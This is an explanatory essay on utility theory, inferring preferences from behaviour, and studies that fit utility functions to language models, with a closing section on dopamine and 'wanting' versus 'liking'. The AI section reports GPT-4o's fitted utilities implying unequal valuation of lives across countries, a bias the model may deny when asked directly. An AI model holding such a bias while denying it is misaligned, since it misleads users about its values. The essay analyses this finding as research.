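# Utility functions as models of motivation, and alternative ways to represent preferences, benefits and evaluations

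## What does it mean for an agent to have a utility function?

A utility function assigns a real number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. It is the standard way to describe an agent's goals in decision theory (the study of how beliefs, desires and choices are related), and economists and artificial intelligence researchers use it too. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a machine. Saying that an agent "has" a utility function can mean quite different things, and the difference matters when someone uses the function to infer what motivates the agent or what would be good for it.

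For the classic utilitarians (Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick), utility was pleasure or happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, economists for a long time largely agreed that people decide by seeking pleasure, and they held that someone prefers X to Y because X yields more of it. Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto attacked this approach around 1900. Pareto argued that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons because nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure. This reversed the order of explanation, and modern theorists start with preferences and construct utility numbers from them.

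### From preferences to numbers

A preference relation specifies, for pairs of options, whether one is at least as good as the other for the agent. A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B". The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them (A ~ B) when both hold.

Suppose there are finitely many options, that the agent can compare any two of them, and that the comparisons are transitive: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The options then form a ranking, possibly with ties, and one can give each option A a number u(A) so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Any such u is an ordinal utility function. Only the order of the numbers is meaningful, as on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. Topaz scores 8 and talc scores 1, which means that topaz scratches talc, not that it is eight times as hard.

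When an agent does not know what will happen, the order of her preferences over outcomes is not enough to determine what she should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She most prefers to be dry with her hands free, then to be dry with an umbrella, and least prefers to be wet. If we assign these outcomes the numbers 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella is worth 5 for certain, while leaving it at home is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so she should take it. If we instead assign them 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers must therefore be meaningful, and a theory of utility has to explain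 what they mean.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave their answer in 1944, building on the same idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed in 1926. They asked about preferences between lotteries. A lottery L yields each of several outcomes x with a stated probability L(x), and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

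EU(L) = Σ L(x) · u(x)

The average is taken over utilities because amounts of money cannot replace them. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* describes the St. Petersburg ticket, which pays $2 if a fair coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one dollar to the expected payment (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8, and so on), so the expected payment is infinite. An agent who maximised expected money would therefore pay any price for the ticket. Daniel Bernoulli concluded in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to a rich man than to a pauper.

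Lotteries can also have lotteries as prizes. The expression pL + (1−p)N stands for a gamble that leads to lottery L with probability p and to lottery N otherwise, and the theory treats it as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result rests on four axioms about the agent's preferences. In the form that Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give them, with slightly different letters, they are:

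- Completeness. Of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other: L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking: for any N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.
- Continuity. A middling option is matched by some mixture of a better and a worse one: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a p between 0 and 1 such that M ~ pL + (1−p)N.

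Independence rests on the idea that a prize one would get with the same probability under either option gives no reason to favour one of them. Continuity can seem implausible at first because it implies that an agent who values $10 would accept some small chance of death to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that people who refuse this gamble in the abstract will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small chance of death. People do violate these axioms, sometimes without seeming foolish, but the theorem is about agents who satisfy them.

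For a finite set of outcomes, a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

The theorem also establishes that if u represents the agent's preferences in this way, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. The scale's zero point and unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

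A sketch of the proof shows where the numbers come from. Let B be the best outcome and W the worst, and suppose the agent is not indifferent between them. By Continuity, for each outcome x there is some chance, call it u(x), at which the agent is indifferent between having x for certain and a gamble that gives B with chance u(x) and W otherwise. By Independence, the agent is also indifferent to replacing every prize in a lottery L with its matching gamble. After the replacement, the only prizes are B and W, and the overall chance of B is Σ L(x) · u(x), which is the expected utility of L. Independence also implies that the agent prefers a larger chance of B to a smaller one. So of any two lotteries, the agent prefers the one that gives the larger chance of B after the replacement.

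### A worked example

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method with a holiday example, adapted here with different figures. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign 1 to Cardiff, the best outcome, and 0 to Amsterdam, the worst. To place Bangkok, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at 0.7, Bangkok gets 0.7.

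These three numbers settle her preferences over every lottery on the three cities. Take two that are hard to rank by eye:

| | Cardiff (1) | Bangkok (0.7) | Amsterdam (0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery L | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.14 + 0 = 0.64 |
| Lottery M | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.63 + 0 = 0.63 |

She narrowly prefers L. If her point of indifference had been 0.75, L would have come to 0.65 and M to 0.675, and she would have preferred M.

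Rescaling the numbers doesn't change any of this. If we multiply every number by 4 and add 1, the cities get 5, 3.8 and 1, and the lotteries come to 3.56 and 3.52, in the same order as before. But if we replace each city's original number with its square root, the cities stay in order while Bangkok moves to about 0.84, and M now scores higher than L. The scale therefore represents how the gap between Bangkok and Amsterdam compares with the gap between Cardiff and Amsterdam, but its zero and unit are arbitrary.

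The scale also does not permit comparisons between people. Two travellers can agree on the order of the cities and on the figure of 0.7, although one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the other cities.

### Deriving the probabilities as well

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities of the outcomes are given, but in most decisions they are not. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather statistics, but she has to judge for herself how well they apply to this mountain today. Leonard Savage dealt with this case in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by replacing lotteries with acts as the objects of preference. An act f assigns an outcome f(s) to each state s that the world might be in. For instance, going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns "miserable wet stroll" to rain and "very comfortable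 stroll" to no rain.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over a rich enough set of acts satisfy his axioms, then there is exactly one probability function P over the states, together with a utility function u (unique up to stretching and shifting, as before), such that the agent ranks acts by

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)).

We can infer a person's beliefs from her preferences between bets. If she can bet on a coin landing heads or tails, with the same prize for either, and she strictly prefers to bet on heads, she presumably thinks heads is more likely. Savage's axioms include a counterpart of Independence and conditions that justify such inferences. The prize must be worth as much to her in one state as in another, and its size must not affect which event she would rather bet on.

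This method cannot infer the beliefs of a person who is indifferent between all outcomes. She might still think rain more likely than sunshine, but she would have no betting preferences from which to infer this, and Savage's axioms exclude her. His set of acts also includes some that nobody could perform, such as one that guarantees a miserable wet stroll even if it does not rain. Richard Jeffrey's later theory assigns both probability and desirability to propositions and does not use Savage's acts.

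### Two readings of the numbers

Wedgwood distinguishes two views of what a utility function is, using labels from the philosophers José Luis Bermúdez and Lara Buchak. On the formalist view, the only psychological facts are about how the agent ranks the options, and the utility function is a convenient way to describe that ranking. On the realist view, how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another is also a psychological fact, and the ranking is evidence of it. For a formalist, "Bangkok has utility 0.7" is shorthand for the traveller's indifference between Bangkok and a certain lottery. A realist thinks her desire for Bangkok over Amsterdam is seven tenths as strong as her desire for Cardiff over Amsterdam, and that this helps explain the indifference.

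The realist reading fits with the Humean account of motivation, on which a desire and a belief together cause an action. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) discusses this account as the traditional picture of folk psychology. In its example, my desire to drink coffee and my belief that the mug in front of me contains coffee together cause me to drink. They also make my drinking intelligible as something done for a reason. Decision theory then looks like a more exact version of this account, with probability in the role of belief, utility in the role of desire, and the expected-utility formula to combine them. David Lewis described decision theory in 1974 as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons".

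This account concerns what causes action, whereas the approach Wedgwood calls neo-Humean concerns what makes a choice rational. On that approach, a rational choice is one that maximises expected utility, where utility measures the agent's own preferences. Wedgwood rejects this and holds that rational choices maximise expected goodness. One could accept the causal account and still agree with him about rationality.

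The theorem by itself supports only the formalist reading. Its axioms are conditions on a ranking, and an agent that meets them "behaves as if it were maximizing" an expected utility (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*), but need not calculate anything. The uniqueness clause covers only functions that value a lottery at the average of its prizes, and other functions can represent the same preferences. If we square the expected utilities in the example above, every pair of lotteries keeps its order, with L now at about 0.41 and M at 0.40, although Bangkok drops from 0.7 to 0.49. The traveller's preferences therefore don't determine which of these two figures is the strength of her desire for Bangkok. A realist can answer that the averaging scale is the simplest one that fits, and that simplicity is a respectable reason for choosing a scale. That may be right, but it is an argument about what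 best explains her preferences, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

The formalist and realist readings also differ in what follows when an axiom fails. Even three outcomes generate infinitely many lotteries, so Completeness requires infinitely many preferences, and Wedgwood doubts that a creature with finite cognitive resources could have them. Many expected-utility theorists reply that it is enough if an agent's preferences could be completed without incoherence. But there may be many ways to complete the ranking, each with its own utility function. In that case, a formalist must accept that the agent has no unique utility function. A realist can still maintain that the agent's desires have definite strengths, but can no longer prove it from the theorem.

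Thoma goes further than formalism about utility and defends the interpretation common in economics, on which even preferences are redescriptions of what an agent chooses or would choose. People act from habit, impulse and a sense of obligation as well as from calculation, and economists have applied the same mathematics to rats and pigeons. A theory that doesn't specify the mental causes of choice can cover all these cases.

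She also argues that the Humean picture fits decision theory less well than it seems to. The desire that explains why I drink coffee is simply for coffee, whereas the preference in the model is for something like coffee in the morning, on a day when I am not late and there is enough left for my flatmate. It is doubtful that people have attitudes to options described in such detail. Most philosophers disagree with her. They hold that preferences are judgements that explain choices, and that a preference identical with the choice could not explain it. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic interpretation is preferable for describing how agents decide, but that the behaviouristic one is indispensable for saying how they should decide.

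### Why one number has had so many jobs

We need to distinguish four notions. Preference is the comparison that the axioms apply to. Motivation is what moves an agent to act, whether or not the agent judges it good. Benefit is what makes an agent's life go better, which may differ from what the agent chooses. An evaluation is a judgement of how good something is, in some respect or overall.

Someone who gives a large sum to charity instead of spending it on lavish dinners prefers giving, at least as far as her choice shows. Her motive could be pity, a feeling of duty, or a wish for her colleagues to notice. The dinners might have benefited her more, and she might judge that a different charity would have been better than either. A utility function fitted to her choices ranks giving above dining and is compatible with all of these possibilities.

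In reinforcement learning, a way of training artificial agents, reward is a number that the agent receives at each time step, and training aims to maximise its sum over time. The field's "reward hypothesis" is roughly that one can express any goal in this form. Shakerinava and colleagues, who are among those trying to derive rewards from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, use "reward" and "utility" interchangeably. Levine points out that reward need not be the agent's motivation, because an agent trained on a reward function often does not adopt that function as its goal, especially when it later operates in circumstances unlike those of its training. He also gives the example of a content recommender whose makers intend it to benefit users but leave "benefit" undefined and measure success by time spent on the platform, so that material that leaves people anxious or addicted can score well.

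A single number came to stand for all this partly for historical reasons. If people always seek pleasure, and pleasure is also what makes their lives go well, then one quantity measures both motivation and benefit. Pareto's successors gave up this psychological theory, but utility remained linked to benefit because many utilitarian philosophers came to define well-being as the satisfaction of preferences rather than as pleasure (though few of them now count every preference).

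According to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, many of economists' generalisations about how people choose are also claims about how they rationally ought to choose, so the utility function that predicts a person's behaviour is also the standard for judging whether that behaviour is rational.

The axioms do not specify what ≽ means. The philosopher John Broome reads it as objective betterness, so that utility measures how good outcomes are, regardless of who prefers them. One can equally read it as "the agent would choose" or "the agent would be better off with". The theorem yields a separate utility function for each relation that satisfies the axioms, but gives no reason to expect these functions to agree.

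In a passage of *Rational Fools* (1977) that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, the economist Amartya Sen objected to using a single ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices. A person with no use for the distinctions between these, Sen wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". He suggested giving each person several rankings: one for narrow self-interest, another for self-interest that includes sympathy with others, and a third for commitments, on which someone may act even against their own interests, broadly conceived.

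## Can observed choices reveal what an agent's utility function is?

In the holiday example, we found the traveller's utility for Bangkok by asking her to compare it with a series of lotteries. But we often cannot ask an agent to do this. A biologist watching a crow, for example, has to infer what it wants from what it does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not guarantee that this is possible. It derives utilities from preferences alone, but it starts from every comparison the agent would make at a single moment, and almost all of these are hypothetical. An observer sees only a handful of actual choices, made one after another. As Richard Ngo notes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), outcomes exclude one another, so we never see an agent choose a lottery, receive its prize and then choose again from the same position.

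### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose a robot twitches aimlessly in a corner. Let h* be the complete history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches, and define

u(h) = 1 if h = h*, and u(h) = 0 for every other history h.

The robot has obtained a utility of 1, the highest available, so its twitching was optimal. If it had done nothing, we could have assigned 1 to the history in which it does nothing. When chance affects what happens, we assign 1 to every history in which the robot moves as it is disposed to move in the circumstances that arise, so its expected utility is again 1.

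Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* argues on these grounds that the arguments for the expected-utility axioms do not show that an agent who satisfies them pursues goals in any ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any history of behaviour, and a reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, extends it to every object in the universe. For example, a stone on a beach perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns its highest value, 1, to the stone lying there.

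An even simpler utility function gives every outcome the same number. As Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, every action maximises it. They add that this description makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. The same is true of the robot's function, because we can write it down only after seeing the twitches and can't use it to predict the next one. According to Riley Harris's summary of *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Adam Bales rejects the claim that we can predict how an agent will behave from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

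### What gives the claim content

One remedy is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. Ngo discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, although she could have stayed put at any point. Suppose she cares only about which city she is in and how much money she has, and that $50 is always worth c to her. Her three choices then require

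u(San Jose) − c ≥ u(San Francisco)
u(Berkeley) − c ≥ u(San Jose)
u(San Francisco) − c ≥ u(Berkeley).

Adding these up cancels the utilities and leaves −3c ≥ 0, which is false if she values money at all. So no utility function of this restricted kind fits her behaviour. If her utility may depend on the whole trip, we can easily fit her behaviour by supposing that she likes going round in a circle, as people on scenic railways do.

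Ngo finds the restriction both too strong and too weak. It excludes reasonable goals, such as an author's wish that at least one person read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment may not contain enough information to settle whether she succeeded. The restriction is also too weak to establish a contradiction in the traveller's choices, because she returns to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburnt, and with memories of the journey. If such differences may affect her utility, the San Francisco she comes back to is a different outcome from the one she left, and the contradiction disappears. The restriction therefore works only once the observer has decided which differences matter, and coherence theorems provide no basis for that decision. Ngo later noted that he was no longer confident in his definitions of coherence over time, though he stood by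 his general argument.

We can sometimes defend a restriction by pointing to how the agent came about. A training process that scores agents on where they end up will tend to eliminate those that spend resources going round in circles, and the remaining agents will probably behave as if outcomes mattered to them. This is a good reason to expect some agents to have simple goals, but it is evidence about their training that supplements what we can learn from watching them choose.

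Another remedy is to ask how useful a utility function is for predicting behaviour, because showing that one exists is too easy. The *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that anything can count as a maximiser, but argues that if you have good reason to model something as one, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. Modelling the twitching robot this way doesn't help, because the function just lists its twitches. But assuming that a chess program wants to win lets us predict that it will take an undefended queen in a position we have never seen.

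Jørgensen and colleagues propose a formal condition for being an agent. In their models, each variable has a mechanism, which for a decision is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing). A variable is a non-trivial agent if its policy is rational for some utility function and would change in response to some change in the mechanisms around it. A commuter who takes the bridge, but would switch to the tunnel if the bridge began to flood every week, meets this condition, while a stone does not. The condition is quite weak, because any policy is rational for a constant utility function, so a device whose policy changed pointlessly in response to its surroundings would also meet it. They cite seven earlier attempts since 2018 to define individual agents with causal or decision-theoretic tools.

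These proposals suggest a way to measure how goal-directed an agent is. We fit a utility function to some of the agent's choices and check how much better than chance the function predicts the rest, preferably in situations where the agent would have to act differently to get the same thing. The twitching robot scores about zero and the chess program scores high. An agent with a goal could still score low if we looked for the wrong kind of goal or if the agent is bad at pursuing it.

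### Opposite goals, same behaviour

If a beginner loses at chess and we assume she played perfectly, we have to conclude that she wanted to lose. To infer her goal correctly, we need to know something about how well she plays. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what an observer can infer without such knowledge.

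In their set-up, a person has a reward function R, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. She also has a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and represents all her skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows her policy π completely, so observing her further would add nothing. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the given policy. So the policy alone does not rule out any reward function.

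Here is a small example with invented numbers. A woman eats when she is hungry and rests when she is full.

| Situation | R for eating | R for resting | −R for eating | −R for resting | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 | Eats |
| Full | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Rests |

A perfect maximiser of R picks the option with the larger R value in each row, so she eats when hungry and rests when full. A perfect minimiser of −R picks the option with the smaller −R value, which is always the same option. Her choices therefore fit both the description that she always gets what she wants and the description that she wants the opposite and always fails. They also fit a third description, that she wants nothing and acts from habit.

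Most people would say that the first description is obviously right and that the others are contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't defend this judgment by appealing to Occam's razor and preferring the simplest explanation. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. We can turn a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy by adding one short instruction (apply the planner to the reward function), so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which is the robot's function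 again on a smaller scale. And if the true pair is (p, R), a program for the pair that reverses both needs little more than two extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the true pair is considerably more complex than these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to specify the size of every such bias. A simplicity test would therefore tend to favour the absurd pairs over the true one. The result depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description, but they argue that no reasonable language would do this.

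This problem is worse than two that people who infer rewards from behaviour already knew about. The first is that the scale of rewards is arbitrary, like that of utilities, which does no harm. The second is that many reward functions can fit what an agent does in a single environment. If the agent acts optimally, watching it in enough environments can remove this ambiguity, but if we don't know how rational it is, even that may not help. Asking the agent what it wants doesn't avoid the problem either, because its answers are part of its behaviour, and we have to assume that it usually knows what it wants and says so.

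Yet people do judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these do not come from observation alone. We need not doubt that the woman likes to eat when she is hungry, but this conclusion rests partly on what we assume about people in general.

### Assumptions about error

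The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always. This is known as Boltzmann choice, or noisy rationality. The probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(β · u(a)) / Σ exp(β · u(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available options b, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes close to always choosing the best option. Take the traveller, for whom Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam had utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. If β is 2, she picks Cardiff over Bangkok about 65% of the time and Bangkok over Amsterdam about 80% of the time. If β is 10, the figures are about 95% and 99.9%.

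An observer can also work backwards from choices to utilities. With two options, the logarithm of the odds of choosing a over b equals β · (u(a) − u(b)), so the frequencies of her choices reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between her utilities. They do not reveal β separately, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves the frequencies unchanged. Reversing the sign of both does too, so ruling out a version of the hungry woman who wants the opposite of what she gets requires assuming that β is positive. That assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though hardly controversial.

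The assumption that errors are random and that serious ones are rare is controversial. Suppose someone means to study in the evenings but spends nine evenings out of ten on her phone. With β set to 1, the formula implies that the phone is worth about 2.2 units more to her than studying. She may say that she is weak-willed and would rather have studied, but the formula cannot treat a choice she makes nearly every night as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that noisy rationality explains human behaviour better on various data sets, but they cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues in which repeated errors of this kind led to wrong inferences about preferences. Evans and colleagues addressed this by including particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, in the model and estimating them together with the preferences.

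A more modest extension allows for lapses of attention. With some small probability ε, the agent picks at random from the n options, so the probability of choosing a becomes (1 − ε) · P(a) + ε/n. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Boltzmann choice with lapses to language models. It fits one utility function to a set of choice tests from economics to check whether the preferences inferred from these tests agree with those inferred from strategic interactions.

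Resource rationality, which Thomas Griffiths and colleagues proposed, gives a reason for the errors. On this view, an agent chooses well given that thinking is costly. She uses the decision procedure d with the highest value of

E[u(what d leads to)] − cost(d).

Suppose that comparing all forty jams in a shop would get a shopper a jam that is better by 0.3 units on average, but the effort would make her worse off by 0.5 units. Then she is right to take the first one that looks acceptable, and an observer who concludes that it is her favourite is mistaken. Taking this effort into account could explain many apparent biases as sensible shortcuts, and it would tell us which planners to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is extremely difficult to do in practice. They also object that explaining our shortcuts by the environments in which our ancestors evolved wrongly assumes that human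 goals are roughly the same as evolution's. We also don't observe how much effort thinking takes, and if we may choose the amounts freely, we can again describe almost any behaviour as optimal.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

Large language models are a convenient test case because an experimenter can ask them thousands of questions and repeat each one many times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They showed models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and told them to respond with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the two outcomes in both orders. They report results for 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, although their appendix lists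 28 open ones. The proprietary models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have since overtaken.

To turn the answers into utilities, they used a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, which has a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

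P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.4, the kayak a mean of 0.2, and both a variance of 0.36. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the fall in poverty about 92% of the time. As with Boltzmann choice, a larger gap makes the choice more predictable, but here some outcomes can have noisier utilities than others.

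The largest models' choices formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% that coin-flipping would produce. Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately on a test set.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested the expected utility property. They treated lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" as further outcomes, estimated a utility for each from the model's choices, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The discrepancy shrank as models became larger. It also shrank when the model had to judge the probabilities for itself, as when the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was compared with the average utility of victories by individual candidates. In these cases, the correlation between the discrepancy and the model's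 score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −67.6%. The test is demanding because the property doesn't hold automatically, as it does on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale. The gaps between utilities here come from how consistently a model chooses between sure outcomes, so agreement between a lottery's utility and the average for its prizes would suggest that the utilities measure something real. The correlation shows that this agreement improves with capability, but it doesn't show how close the agreement is.

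### Wording, order and forced answers

One objection is that the utilities may depend on how the experimenter words the question. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors, rephrasing the request, relabelling the options and placing the question inside a long programming task. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, which is good evidence, at least for these two models, that the ranking doesn't just reflect the wording. But a correlation across a whole list can be high even if many close comparisons reverse, and the tests varied the question more than the description of the outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies the outcomes, changing one option by degrees while keeping the other option and the question the same. It asks the question both with and without an invitation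 to reason first. As the option steadily improves, a model with a stable utility function should change its choice at most once.

A more serious difficulty is that the order of the options can affect the choice. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that answering "A" regardless of order indicates indifference when the model has to give one letter. They therefore average over the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and found that the resulting utilities predicted unseen choices much better.

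Indifference is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. The model might have no settled view, or it might have a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor regards them as equally good. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. The published example jumps to $10,000, so it doesn't test this. The required format also makes completeness hard to test, because a model that may only answer "A" or "B" cannot decline to compare. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but they measure it in models that are not allowed to abstain.

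The basic finding has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and four kinds of outcome: religions, animals, countries and policies. In all 28 combinations, the fitted utilities correctly predicted at least 88.9% of the choices not used for fitting. The average was 94.4%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

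The agreement may not extend to other ways of asking. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models for numbers instead of choices. Suppose a model states that someone would pay $40 for a kettle and $25 for a toaster. To be consistent, it should also state that $15 would make up for receiving the toaster instead of the kettle. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were judging what some person would want, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. It does show that consistent choices between pairs don't guarantee consistent prices, which is also true of people.

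### From a good fit to a motive

Unlike the twitching robot's function, the utilities in these studies predict answers that were not used to fit them, so it is a substantive finding that a language model's choices form a ranking. But a ranking could reflect the model's goals, its beliefs about what people regard as good, or the character it is playing. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and obtained different utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The model can hardly have been motivated by all of these at once. A defender can reply that the utilities that matter are those of the model's default character, because that is the one users deal with.

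The same caution applies to their most widely discussed result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They fitted a curve of the form a · ln(N) + b to the utilities of outcomes involving N lives in each country and calculated the exchange rate from the curves, without observing the model make such a trade. Asked directly, the model may deny valuing one population above another. Its pairwise answers may well reveal a bias that the denial conceals, but both are replies to questions, and neither shows what the model would do if it had lives to save.

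Better evidence comes from inside the model or from its behaviour in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity, and that it did so more accurately in larger models. This counts against the view that the utilities are merely the experimenter's summary of the answers. However, a model could represent how good an outcome is without that representation influencing its behaviour. Testing this would require altering the representation and seeing whether behaviour changed.

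They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the one with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities also predict answers in a different format, though saying which painting to save is very different from acting to save it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and, according to its subtitle, found "A Utility-Behavior Gap" in language models. We would expect such a gap if the rankings are mostly evaluations, which a model can state consistently without being motivated by them.

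## Are wanting, enjoying, choosing and judging good the same thing?

We can know how a language model ranks outcomes without knowing whether the ranking influences what it does. Experimenters can get closer to an answer with animals, because they can alter one part of the brain's reward system and observe which responses change. If a single quantity both motivated an animal to act and measured its enjoyment, a drug that increased the animal's motivation should also increase its enjoyment.

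### Wanting without enjoying

In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that dopamine, a chemical that certain brain cells use to send signals, produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. To test this, the psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues needed a sign of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal works for a reward, so they used facial expressions. Human infants, apes, monkeys and rats all respond to sweet tastes with movements such as licking their lips, and to bitter tastes by gaping. Since nobody can be certain what a rat feels, Berridge puts quotation marks around "liking" when he means the reaction that these expressions measure. He does the same with "wanting", meaning the power of a reward, or of a cue associated with it, to attract an animal and make it act.

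*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Yet when experimenters infused a sweet solution into their mouths, they showed normal "liking" expressions. They could even learn to dislike a sweet taste, and then gaped at it. The rats apparently still enjoyed food, even though they had lost the motivation to eat it.

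Extra dopamine increases motivation. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) compared ordinary mice with mutants that had 70% more dopamine in the gaps between brain cells. The mice had to run down an alley to reach a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. The mutants learned the task in fewer trials, left the start box sooner, and paused and turned back less often. Their speed while running was about the same as that of the ordinary mice, so better running ability doesn't explain these differences. But when the mice drank sugar solutions of three strengths, the mutants showed no more "liking" than the others, and slightly less at the highest strength. Sweeter solutions produced more "liking" expressions overall, so the test was sensitive enough to detect differences in enjoyment. However, a lifelong mutation may have other effects on the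 brain, so briefer interventions provide a useful check.

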